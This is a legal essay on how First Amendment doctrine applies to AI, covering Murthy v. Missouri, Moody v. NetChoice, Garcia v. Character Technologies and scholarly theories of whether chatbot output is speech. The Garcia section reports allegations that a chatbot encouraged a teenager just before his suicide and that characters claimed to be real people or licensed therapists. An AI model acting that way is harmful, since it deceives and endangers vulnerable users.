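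The plaintiffs' past experience mattered mainly as a guide to that risk, and they had trouble showing traceability, the link between the injury and the defendant. The Court wanted evidence that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted a particular plaintiff's post on it. The lower courts had treated the government and the platforms as two large blocs. But the platforms had their own reasons to moderate, and had started removing COVID-19 posts before most of their contacts with officials took place.

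Most of the plaintiffs' examples failed to link a platform's restrictions to government pressure. The states relied on a Louisiana legislator's post about children and vaccines but never said when Facebook acted on it. Three doctors complained of restrictions on Twitter and LinkedIn but pointed to messages between the White House and Facebook. Jim Hoft, who runs a news site, blamed the FBI for a Twitter policy on hacked material, although his own statement showed that Twitter had instead applied its rule on intimate images. Jill Hines, a health activist, came closest, but Facebook had begun restricting her before almost all of its contacts with the White House and the CDC.

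Even Hines could not show likely future injury, because the pressure had peaked in 2021 and largely faded by the time she sued. The plaintiffs replied that they were now censoring themselves, but the Court held that people can't create standing by harming themselves out of fear of speculative future harm. They also argued that platforms still enforced policies adopted under pressure. The problem there was redressability, because an order against officials would not make Facebook change a policy it was free to keep. An AI user could easily face the same problem. If a developer trained its model to refuse a question because an official had pressured it, and later chose to keep the refusal, an injunction against the official would not make the model answer.

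Finally, the plaintiffs claimed a right to listen, arguing that they had lost the chance to read what others would have posted. The Court recognises a right to receive information, but said this theory would let any user sue over anyone else's censorship. A listener needs a concrete, specific connection to the speaker, and the plaintiffs could not name one act of moderation that had harmed them as readers.

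This part of the ruling could matter a lot for AI, because Volokh, Lemley and Henderson base their case for protecting AI output mainly on readers' rights. A chatbot user may be better placed than the *Murthy* plaintiffs because she can prove that the model refused to answer a specific question. She would still have to show that an official caused the refusal.

The Court did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment, or rule on the Fifth Circuit's view that strong encouragement is enough for a violation. Justice Alito, writing for the three dissenters, thought at least one plaintiff had standing and called the messages to Facebook "virtual demands". The Fifth Circuit's opinion no longer binds any court, though Volokh thinks some judges may still find its reasoning persuasive.

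### How the suit ended

The case went back to Judge Doughty, who ruled in November 2024 that the plaintiffs might still prove standing and let them seek more evidence. On his first day in office, President Trump signed an executive order accusing the Biden administration of censoring Americans through social media companies. Two of the plaintiffs took jobs with the defendants: Jay Bhattacharya became director of the National Institutes of Health, and Martin Kulldorff joined the health department.

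The remaining parties signed a settlement dated 23 March 2026, and Doughty approved it two days later, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from threatening platforms with punishment to get protected posts removed, and from directing moderation decisions. It lasts ten years and covers only the plaintiffs' own posts on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. It does not bind the White House or the FBI. If an agency breaks the terms, the plaintiffs must give it at least 15 business days to fix the breach. After that, the judge can do little more than order the agency to retract what it said.

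The Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* presents the settlement as a bar on "the federal government", but it names only three agencies, and the government admitted nothing. DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish*, points out that by 2026 the government had political reasons to endorse the accusations against it, so the settlement was hardly adversarial. But she overstates the opposite case when she writes that the Supreme Court found no proof that these agencies had ever sought to threaten platforms. The Court found that the plaintiffs had not traced their injuries to the agencies.

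The Justice Department (2026) settled a related suit, *Children's Health Defense v. Biden*, at the same time. In May it also settled *Berenson v. Biden*, which was before the Second Circuit. These settlements do not answer the question that *Murthy* avoided, and none creates a precedent that an AI company or its users could rely on.

### Why the NRA could sue and Facebook's users could not

*Vullo* and *Murthy*, decided within a month of each other, differed in what each plaintiff could show and what it asked for. They can look contradictory because in both cases the government had spoken to someone other than the plaintiff.

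| | *Bantam Books* | *Vullo* | *Murthy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the message | A book distributor | Insurers | Social media platforms |
| Who sued | Four publishers | The NRA | Two states and five users |
| Link between the message and the loss | The distributor testified that he complied to avoid court | An alleged deal between Vullo and Lloyd's | Dates, platforms and topics that mostly did not match |
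| What the judges worked from | A trial judge's findings | Allegations they had to assume were true | Evidence gathered for a preliminary injunction |
| What the plaintiffs wanted | An end to the notices | Damages for past harm | An order against future pressure |

A company that receives the threat itself can make its case much more easily. It has the letter, knows why it changed its policy, and does not have to prove what another business would have done if the official had said nothing. Facebook could have brought the case that its users lost, but did not. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a House committee in 2024 that the government's pressure had been wrong and that he regretted not having been more outspoken.

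Companies have good reasons to stay quiet. Alito listed some in his dissent: large platforms depend on Section 230, are exposed to antitrust cases and need American diplomats to help them with foreign regulators. Broadcasters depend on licences from the Federal Communications Commission. In September 2025 its chairman, Brendan Carr, said that broadcasters could deal with the comedian Jimmy Kimmel "the easy way or the hard way". ABC suspended Kimmel's show at once, though it returned the following week. Volokh thinks Carr's remarks may have been an unconstitutional threat. Leading AI developers also have federal contracts to protect, and a later section covers the demands officials have sent them.

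### What could make the rule enforceable

Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026) that *Vullo* set a much stricter rule than many judges have noticed. Before 2024, some courts found coercion only when a threat was strong enough to "overwhelm" the company. Lakier says that test ignores how readily businesses give in to milder pressure. On her reading, officials may never deliberately use threats or promises to get around the First Amendment, however small the threat and whether or not it works.

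People who work with financial regulators took a narrower view. Bloomberg Government's *Financial Regulators See Win in High Court's Narrow NRA Ruling* quotes one researcher who thought the justices had agreed only that Vullo had gone far over the line, wherever that line was. A former insurance commissioner expected regulators to keep issuing guidance on reputational risk, though perhaps without singling out particular groups.

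Lakier has the better reading of the test. The Court asked whether someone could reasonably understand a message as a threat, rather than whether it overwhelmed anyone, and it treated inducements like threats. But as she acknowledges, the Court did not expressly reject stricter lower-court decisions. Her rule is also hard to enforce when a threat fails, because users lose nothing and so have no standing, and the company may prefer to drop the matter. She concludes that courts will need help from other branches of government.

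Volokh asks whether persuasion can be unlawful even without a threat. The Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, does not apply if you search your roommate's papers on your own initiative and take what you find to the police, but it may apply if the police *ask* you to search, even though they have not forced you. He suggests that officials who ask a platform to remove speech may be using it in the same way. He also considers distinguishing occasional requests from an organised programme. Courts let airport screeners tell the police about drugs they happen to notice, but the Ninth Circuit objected to an official policy of encouraging and paying for such reports.

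He admits he is unsure about this, and the opposing case is strong. An official may ask a newspaper to delay a story because it would expose an intelligence source, and the editor may be glad to know. Someone accused of misconduct in a forthcoming article may send evidence that the article is wrong. A ban on organised contact could also stop the CDC from answering a platform's questions during an epidemic. Since *Vullo* expressly allows officials to try to persuade, courts will probably keep looking for a threat, and any wider limit would have to come from Congress.

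The Senate Commerce Committee was considering four ideas when Volokh testified in October 2025. The first would require agencies to be open about their communications with private companies on matters affecting Americans' speech. The second would set new guidelines restricting officials from influencing how platforms moderate protected speech, and the third would give platforms a way to report pressure. The fourth, which concerns AI directly, would have Congress stop existing federal AI programmes, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, from curtailing speech in the name of preventing harm. Volokh called the ideas promising but said they would need careful drafting, partly because AI platforms may call for different rules from social media. A narrower proposal by Will Duffield, an analyst at the Cato Institute, would make officials disclose their communications with social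 media platforms. His proposed Jawboning Transparency Act appears among the essays in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Jawboning*.

Disclosure looks like the most useful of these options for ordinary users. Congress can't waive the constitutional requirement of standing, and a reporting system works only if a nervous company decides to use it. A public record of who contacted which company, when and about what would give users the details that the *Murthy* plaintiffs were missing.

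## Moody v. NetChoice: are choices made by algorithm protected?

While the *Murthy* plaintiffs blamed federal officials for what platforms took down, Florida and Texas blamed the platforms, and in 2021 both states passed laws to stop them from removing or hiding certain posts. The dispute over those laws led to *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court's fullest discussion so far of whether a company is speaking when it uses software to choose what people see. AI developers will cite it to argue that deciding how a model behaves is an editorial choice.

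### The Florida and Texas laws

Florida's law covers online services with more than $100 million in annual revenue or 100 million monthly users. These services may not push posts by or about political candidates down a feed, or disfavour a news organisation because of what it publishes. They may change their moderation rules only once every 30 days. If they remove a post, they must send the user a "thorough rationale" within seven days. Users can sue for up to $100,000 per violation.

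The Texas law covers social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States. With a few exceptions, it bars them from blocking, demoting or otherwise disfavouring a post because of its viewpoint. The state's solicitor general told the Supreme Court that a platform could remove every post about Al-Qaeda, but could not remove only the posts that supported it.

NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), two trade associations whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws. Trial judges blocked both. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, mostly upheld the block on Florida's law. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, held that content moderation is "not speech" and lifted the block on Texas's law.

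### Why the Supreme Court sent both cases back

On 1 July 2024 all nine justices voted to vacate both appeals rulings because neither court had properly analysed NetChoice's facial challenges. To succeed, NetChoice had to show that each law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones. A court must first work out everything the law covers, then decide which applications violate the First Amendment and weigh them against the rest.

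Neither appeals court had done this. Both sides had argued about Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, and nobody had established whether the laws also governed Gmail's filtering, customer reviews on Etsy or payments between friends on Venmo. A state might be free to regulate Facebook's messaging service but not its News Feed, because delivering a private message may involve much less editorial choice than putting together a feed.

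Justice Kagan's majority opinion discussed the feeds anyway, because otherwise the Fifth Circuit would presumably have repeated its mistake. That discussion had five votes. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, called it dicta, meaning remarks that do not bind lower courts. Even if he is right, a trial judge would take a risk by ignoring instructions that five justices gave for the same litigation.

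### When hosting becomes speaking

Kagan began with *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply when a newspaper attacked their record. The justices had some sympathy with the complaint that a few media companies had too much power over public opinion, but they held that the state could not take over the editor's job of choosing what to print.

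*Hurley* (1995) applied the same principle to a St. Patrick's Day parade in Boston. The organisers let in almost everyone but refused a gay and lesbian group that wanted to march with a message of pride. The Court held that Massachusetts could not make them accept the group, because organisers can reject the few messages they dislike most even if their parade is otherwise open and has no single theme.

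The Supreme Court ruled against two other hosts. In *PruneYard* (1980), it held that California could require a shopping mall to let people hand out leaflets, because the mall's owner did not claim to be expressing anything. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools wanted to keep military recruiters off campus because they objected to the military's hiring policies. The Court held that a school does not speak when it hosts job interviews. It might have ruled differently if Congress had tried to control what happened in class.

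Under these cases, a host is engaged in its own expression if it selects or arranges other people's speech according to its own view of what belongs, and if a forced addition would change the result. Kagan thought the Facebook and YouTube feeds met this test because both companies publish rules on what they disfavour and write algorithms to apply them. In one quarter of 2021, Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of content it considered hate speech.

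Texas argued that nobody would mistake a user's post for the platform's opinion. Kagan answered that the Court had never made a compiler's protection depend on the risk of such a mistake, and that viewers may hold a platform responsible for its feed as a whole. Alito disagreed because both *PruneYard* and *FAIR* had mentioned that the audience was unlikely to be confused. Kagan's view would help AI developers, because a state could otherwise argue that no user takes a chatbot's answer for its developer's opinion.

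Texas's stated aim also counted against the law. The state said it wanted to correct the balance of views on the platforms, and Kagan wrote that this aim would fail even intermediate scrutiny. She contrasted it with the aim of rules that made cable companies carry local television stations. Those rules also interfered with editorial choices, but the Court upheld them in 1997 because the government wanted to keep local broadcasting in business. A state can therefore still regulate a feed if it has a good enough reason that does not depend on which opinions the feed favours.

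### What the justices left open

In a footnote, the majority did not decide whether a feed is anyone's expression if its algorithm responds "solely to how users act online". Facebook's feed differs because its rules contain many judgments that apply to every user, whatever that user likes to read.

Justice Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about how technology might weaken the link between a human choice and what users see. If people at a platform decide to remove posts promoting a candidate and write an algorithm to find them, she thought the First Amendment protects their decision even though software does most of the deleting. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts that user will like. She also left open whether a human being has chosen to reject any particular view when a platform's owners simply tell an AI tool to remove "hateful"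 content and a large language model works out what counts as hateful.

Barrett also pointed out that foreign companies located abroad have no First Amendment rights. A platform may therefore have a weaker claim if executives overseas decide which views it carries, even if Americans write the code. Chinese AI developers with American users could face the same objection.

Alito, who was more sceptical, distinguished a poetry anthology, which expresses its editors' opinion of which poems deserve attention, from a directory of neighbours' phone numbers, which expresses nothing. He would generally require a host to show that it exercises editorial discretion, that its compilation makes some collective point, and that the forced speech would affect that message. He thought NetChoice had not shown enough, partly because the platforms would not disclose how their algorithms worked.

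He also doubted that a feed resembles a newspaper. He calculated that Facebook and YouTube each produce about 1.3 billion times as much data every day as an issue of the *New York Times* contains, which he thought made a shared message hard to find. He added that newspaper editors once marked up typescript by hand, whereas platforms increasingly use AI whose decisions even its programmers do not fully understand. He asked whether the Court should "at least think about" this difference.

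The argument from size seems weak, because a platform that bans praise of terrorism expresses the same judgment whether it applies the rule to a hundred posts or a billion. The point about AI is harder to answer. Volokh, who favours protecting AI output, noted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* that lower courts were now especially likely to consider the point.

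### How lower courts have used the decision

Some judges have used *Moody* mainly as a guide to facial challenges. In *From Gods to Google*, Aviel, Kaminski and colleagues give the example of a 2024 Ninth Circuit ruling on a California law about children's online privacy. The court still applied strict scrutiny to the law's demand for impact reports, because that demand raised the same First Amendment problem for every business it covered. A facial challenge can therefore still work against a duty that is the same for every business, which may help AI companies that object to a uniform disclosure rule. Aviel, Kaminski and colleagues also complain that the Supreme Court ignored *303 Creative*, a case about wedding websites that a later section covers.

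The Ninth Circuit came closer to answering the question about algorithms in September 2025. Another California law, SB 976, bars platforms from showing minors feeds based on their personal data unless a parent consents. Nelson (2025), in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, wrote for the court that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it carries out human editorial directions, and that one that only gives users what they appear to want probably is not. He called AI "a doctrinal and factual question mark all its own". NetChoice could not sue for its members over whether their algorithms are expressive, since each company's algorithm works differently. Its facial challenge also failed, because it had not shown how the law would apply to the thousands of other sites that might be covered, from Airbnb to chess.com.

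Meta, Google and TikTok then sued in their own names. On 5 August 2026, Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, refused to block the feed rules. According to MLex's *Meta, TikTok, Google denied injunction against Calif. social-media addiction law* (2026), he found that the companies had not shown that their feeds convey a message or reflect human editorial judgment. Each company had argued that its feed conveys a message to users, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". Davila thought the software was only predicting what would keep users engaged, and he called the feed "merely a mirror" of their own interests. Later that month, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026), he refused to suspend the rules while the companies appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

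The ruling has drawn strong criticism. Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, argues that guessing what will interest a reader is itself an opinion, and that publishers make such guesses all the time. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, adds that the law makes it harder for minors to find lawful material they enjoy. Masnick is right that an editor who tries to please readers is still an editor, but an editor has usually read the article. The *Moody* majority also deliberately left open whether the First Amendment protects this kind of feed, so Davila was free to rule as he did.

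Judge Robert Hinkle, who has the Florida case again, had been more favorable to the platforms in June. His *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, 2026) describes the state's law as viewpoint-based. Florida argued that algorithms choose what users see without human involvement. Hinkle disagreed, writing that people adopt the standards and build algorithms that incorporate them, so "the First Amendment applies to mixed curation" (quoted in Masnick, 2026, *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey*). He noted that the Supreme Court had spoken of editorial judgments *influencing* a feed, which does not require them to determine everything in it.

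Even so, Hinkle did not rule for either side without a trial. He had scheduled the trial for 8 September 2026, according to Washington County News' *Tech law fight continues into 2026*. The June order left the law blocked, as it had been since 2021.

Hinkle's and Davila's rulings may be compatible. Hinkle had evidence that six platforms' written standards affected what appeared in their feeds. Davila considered rules about personalised recommendations, and the companies mostly described their message as a prediction about the user. An AI developer would want to present the kind of evidence Hinkle saw.

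### A written specification for a model

Some developers already publish something similar. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Anthropic uses a document it calls a constitution to train its model Claude. The constitution mostly explains values and the reasons for them, but it also sets a few absolute limits.

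A developer could present such a document as its version of Facebook's Community Standards. People wrote it, it states what they think a model should and should not say, and engineers train the model to follow it. Its limits apply to every user, which distinguishes the model from a feed that only follows user behaviour. A model that answers almost everything and refuses a few requests also resembles the Boston parade. Under a version of the Texas law for chatbots, a developer could have its model refuse to discuss Nazism at all, but could not have it explain Nazi ideology while declining to promote it. *Moody* gives the developer a good argument against such a law, especially if legislators say they want to correct a political bias.

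The state's first reply would be that a chatbot writes new text, whereas a feed compiles posts that already exist. This distinction may not help the state much, since Kagan wrote that editorial discretion is protected whether or not the content comes from third parties. But nobody at OpenAI reads an answer before the user does, whereas a newspaper's editors can read an article before they print it.

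The state could also use Barrett's example of the AI tool and "hateful" content. A long specification gives a model far more direction than one word, but the model still has to decide what honesty or harm means in a particular conversation. OpenAI's October revision makes this argument easier to make, because the company retired much of its detailed style guidance and relies more on the model's judgment where instructions run out. The emphasis on human intent may also help the state, which could say that a model designed to serve what each user values is Davila's mirror again, at least outside the firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

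Some answers depart from the model's specification. If a model invents a criminal record for a real person even though its specification calls for honesty, the developer can hardly say that it chose this statement, and the specification would be evidence that the developer wanted the opposite.

Occasional departures from the written standards should not defeat the whole claim, at least on Hinkle's reasoning, because the standards need only influence the result. A court should ask which decision the law interferes with. An order to rewrite the specification, or to train the model to favour different opinions, would override a choice that people can be shown to have made. Editorial judgment is a poor defence to a lawsuit over the invented criminal record, because that lawsuit does not override any such choice. Whether the false answer is still speech, perhaps because of the reader's rights,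 is part of the dispute in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

Publishing a specification will not be enough. A company could publish principles and ignore them in training, so a judge should ask how engineers used the document and how often the finished model follows it. The developer would also have to make the case separately for each service. If it rents out servers on which customers run any model they like, that part of its business looks more like the mall in *PruneYard*, even if its own chatbot qualifies as expression.

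Claiming a model's answers as its own speech could also expose a company to liability. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes a trade-off for platforms, in which material that loses Section 230 protection because the platform helped create it should gain First Amendment protection as the platform's own expression. The law firm notes that Davila's ruling casts doubt on whether the material would gain that First Amendment protection. A developer could therefore be liable as the author of an answer and still fail to persuade a judge that the answer expresses anything.

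## Garcia v. Character Technologies: is a chatbot's output speech?

In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Orlando, Florida, had to consider whether a chatbot's replies are speech. In May 2025 she said she was not prepared to hold that they are, and the case settled before a higher court could review her ruling. Legal scholars and advocacy groups have answered the question most fully, but they disagree about who is speaking when a chatbot replies and whether that matters.

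### The lawsuit

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which people chat with AI "characters" such as celebrities and figures from fiction. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google. They left after Google refused in 2021 to release LaMDA to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies.

Sewell Setzer III began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) recounts his mother Megan Garcia's allegations about what followed. Sewell talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were sexual, and he wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with Daenerys Targaryen. He became withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. In February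 2024 his parents confiscated his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the Daenerys character what it would say if he could come home right now. The chatbot encouraged him, and he killed himself moments later.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024. She argued that the company had been negligent and that the app was a defective product. She also accused it of deceiving users, because many of its characters insisted they were real people and some posed as licensed therapists.

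The company answered that the First Amendment barred every claim. Its motion, as quoted by the think tank AEI, cites a long line of cases in which judges dismissed suits blaming the media for a suicide or a killing. In 1979, for example, a federal judge in Florida dismissed a claim that television networks had addicted a boy to violent programmes and so led him to commit violence. The company also argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote, and that Garcia's suit would interfere with it.

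### What the judge decided

Judge Anne Conway ruled on the company's motion to dismiss on 21 May 2025. Like the justices in *Vullo*, she had to assume the plaintiff's allegations were true. She first let the company rely on its users' rights. People normally cannot assert someone else's rights in court, but judges often let sellers assert their customers' rights. In 1976 the U.S. Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law that allowed women to buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position.

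The company then had to show that its users were receiving speech. It compared its chatbots to characters in video games and to people talking on social media, both of which the First Amendment covers. Conway asked how they were alike. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and she found that the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". The output seemed to her closer to Justice Barrett's example in *Moody* of an AI tool that determines on its own what is hateful. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage".

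Courthouse News reported that Conway said large language models "are not speech", which overstates the ruling. The company argued that the case should be dismissed because the output is speech, and she declined to dismiss it on that ground. The company could have made the same argument again after both sides had gathered evidence, and another judge would be free to disagree with her. She had no reason to decide whether the First Amendment protects a developer's own expression, because the company relied on its users' rights.

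Garcia had asked the court to go further. Her lawyers argued that speech requires a speaker who intends to convey a message, and that a language model has no intentions in the human sense. According to the National Constitution Center, they relied partly on a 1983 appeals ruling about a supposedly talking cat, in which the judges said in a footnote that the cat had no free-speech rights. Conway also cited that case in a footnote, to say that a chatbot is not a person, which was not in dispute. She agreed with the company that the intent test Garcia wanted is meant for conduct, such as burning a flag, but she thought that words, too, must express something to count as speech.

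Conway also let the product claims go ahead. American courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, so readers cannot sue a publisher over a defective idea. She held that the app is a product as far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app rather than from the ideas it expresses. Garcia had complained that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems, and gave its characters human mannerisms, such as appearing to type. Conway dismissed only one claim in full, for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

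### Criticism of the ruling

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman attacks almost every part of the decision. He thinks stringing words together is what speech means, and the only real question is who is speaking. He suggests that the company avoided that question on purpose, because calling the output its own would have made it harder to deny being the publisher if somebody sued it for defamation.

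Goldman's definition is a little too broad. The trading program in *Vartuli* also produced words, but the Second Circuit denied it protection because customers were supposed to follow its signals mechanically. That exception doesn't fit Character.AI, whose users read the replies, think about them and answer.

Conway's use of Barrett's example is harder to defend. Barrett wrote only for herself, and she asked questions without answering them. Her questions were also about whether a human *speaker* had made an expressive choice, but Character Technologies had based its defence on readers' rights, and Conway had just allowed it to do so. Whether anyone at the company chose a particular sentence does not settle whether a user has a right to read it.

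Goldman also rejects the distinction between an app and the ideas in it, because designing an app is part of how its developer expresses itself. That seems right for a character's mannerisms, which are much like a novelist's choices about dialogue, but less convincing for a missing age check or a missing button for reporting problems. Goldman argued that a missing age check could never be a defect, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require one. Five weeks after Conway's ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, so that argument no longer works for every kind of site.

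### The attempt at an early appeal and the settlement

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that a defendant in federal court usually cannot appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The judge can allow an early appeal if it would settle a disputed question of law that controls the case and might end the case sooner. Character Technologies asked Judge Conway for permission to appeal early. FIRE offered a brief in support, as did two digital-rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025).

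FIRE argued that early rulings on a new technology tend to have lasting influence, citing a 1997 appeals decision on Section 230 that hundreds of courts have since followed. Conway did not consider the argument because she refused to accept any of the outside briefs, calling them unhelpful to her decision, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025).

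News came a week later that she had also refused the appeal. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would continue even if the company won on appeal, and that the appeals court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations. The second reason is sensible because a user who asks for tax advice and a child who believes he is talking to his girlfriend may not be receiving the same kind of thing, and an appeals court could have relied only on the complaint.

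In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings disclosed no terms and contained no admission of liability. Conway's court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). By then Character Technologies had stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended chats.

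Character Technologies is now unlikely to be the company that takes the question to an appeals court, because it is in bankruptcy. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general demanded that any sale of the business include safeguards for children and for users' private chats (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

### The right to receive information

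The company's defence rested on the right to receive speech, which the First Amendment does not mention but the Supreme Court has recognised for decades. In 1962 Congress told the Post Office to hold back certain mail from abroad that officials judged to be communist propaganda, and to deliver it only if the addressee sent back a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, an American writer and publisher, sued over a copy of the *Peking Review*. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Court struck down the law because it burdened the addressee's rights, without asking whether the magazine's publisher in China had any.

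Consumers won a similar case in 1976, when Virginia barred pharmacists from advertising the prices of prescription drugs. But the right to receive information can be weak. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear the Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel in person, but the government refused to let him into the country. The Court accepted that the professors' First Amendment rights were at stake but ruled against them because the government had given a legitimate reason for keeping him out.

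Humans wrote the magazine, the advertisements and Mandel's lectures, and the Court has not decided whether the right to receive extends to words that no human composed. The main theories of AI output differ on this point. One way to compare them is to imagine that a state orders every chatbot to describe the state's new road tolls as a success.

### If the output is someone's speech, or readers have a right to it

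As an earlier section explained, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson would protect AI output mainly for the sake of its readers. FIRE (2025) puts more weight on the model's developers and users. In its view, developers express themselves when they choose training data and reward some answers over others, much as the organisers of the Boston parade in *Hurley* expressed themselves by choosing who could march. Users also express themselves by steering the conversation. FIRE doesn't think a court has to decide which contribution matters more. In *AI and the First Amendment* (2026), Barthold, who works at the think tank TechFreedom, also classes AI output as speech rather than conduct. He argues that treating it as speech has clearly better results than letting the government decide what AI may say.

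FIRE claims that other courts have already assumed this. Its main example is a 2024 ruling that blocked a California law against deceptive election "deepfakes", realistic fake images or recordings of candidates. The ruling is weaker support than FIRE suggests because the plaintiff, Christopher Kohls, had used AI to make a parody video and posted it himself. He was an obvious human speaker, which a chatbot's reply to a question lacks.

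The toll order would almost certainly fail under this theory. If the answer is the developer's speech, the state is forcing a company to express an official opinion, which *Barnette* and *Wooley* forbid. The order also favours one view of the tolls over another, so it would face strict scrutiny. If a user uses a chatbot to draft a letter against the tolls, the order would put the state's praise for them into her letter.

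A claim based only on the reader's rights is slightly less straightforward. The Post Office withheld Lamont's magazine, whereas a chatbot could give a full and critical answer and then add the state's sentence. In practice, though, the order would often replace part of the answer. A model that would have reported that traffic had not fallen would have to call the tolls a success, and the reader would lose the assessment she asked for. Her claim would also avoid the problem that defeated the users in *Murthy*, because a published statute would show exactly why the answer had changed.

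Supporters of this theory worry that governments could otherwise control what chatbots say. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, warned that without protection a government could bar chatbots from recognising more than two genders. FIRE imagines a state that bans AI systems from criticising officials, or incumbents who stop them from writing campaign material for challengers.

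### If the output is nobody's speech, but people use it to listen and speak

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks these writers have put AI output in the wrong legal category. Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), goes through the possible speakers and rejects each one:

- The developer is not speaking, because it builds a model to say almost anything, including things that nobody at the company has thought of or would agree with. A child's words are not her parents' speech either.
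- The user is not speaking, because she asks the model for something she doesn't already have. If she asked a friend the same question, the friend's answer would not be her speech.
- The model has no constitutional rights.
- A corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so it cannot turn output that is no person's speech into its own.

As a quick proof that a model will mostly express opinions its makers do not share, Salib suggests asking it for its favourite number, a question with infinitely many possible answers. The argument about developers holds for most of what a chatbot says, but it is weaker where a company has trained its model to take a particular position. Salib calls it nearly impossible to make a model reliably express one's own thoughts. But a company can sometimes show that an answer reflects a choice its staff made, if the subject is covered in a written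 specification such as OpenAI's.

Salib still thinks the First Amendment limits how the government can regulate AI output. It also protects activities and tools that help people speak, such as listening, loudspeakers and theatres, though less strongly than speech itself. He places AI output in this category, where courts apply intermediate scrutiny or a more lenient test. He wants lawmakers to be able to pass safety rules, including bans on dangerous outputs, that might not survive strict scrutiny.

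His disagreement with Volokh, Lemley and Henderson is therefore narrower than his title implies. Both sides would let a reader object when the state interferes with a chatbot's answers, but they differ over how good the state's reasons have to be.

The toll order should also fail under Salib's theory. The state's only purpose is to change what people hear about its tolls, and the *Moody* majority thought a similar aim would fail even intermediate scrutiny. Salib describes lawmakers' discretion as significant but not limitless.

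The risk comes from the more lenient tests and better-disguised orders. A state might require chatbots to rely on "official statistics" about transport and say it wants to prevent errors. A judge applying strict scrutiny would ask whether the state could correct errors less intrusively, such as by publishing the figures itself. Under a standard like the one in *Mandel*, a legitimate-sounding reason might be enough to uphold the order.

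### If speech requires intent

Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, go further than Salib. They argue that speech in the constitutional sense requires someone who means to communicate, and that generative models have no intentions. On this view, a model's output is not speech, so the First Amendment does not protect it and users have no speech right to receive it. They add that protecting the output would do little to serve the purposes of free speech, such as self-government and self-expression, and would make it harder for governments to deal with misinformation.

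TLPC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Colorado, made a related argument in a brief supporting Garcia. Copyright law does not protect material created without a human author, and the brief urged courts to treat the First Amendment the same way. The comparison is weak because copyright and free speech serve different purposes. A state can't forbid people to publish a bare fact, such as yesterday's rainfall, even though nobody can own the copyright in it.

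It makes sense for a court to require intent when it has to tell a protest from an ordinary act. If a man burns a draft card, observers need some reason to think he is saying something. It is less obvious why a reader's rights should depend on intent, since people also learn from things that have none. A state that ordered every thermometer to read two degrees low would be manipulating what people know about the weather. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison could reply that the problem with such an order is deception, and that not every official deception violates the First Amendment. That is true, but it leaves citizens relying on other laws to stop such orders.

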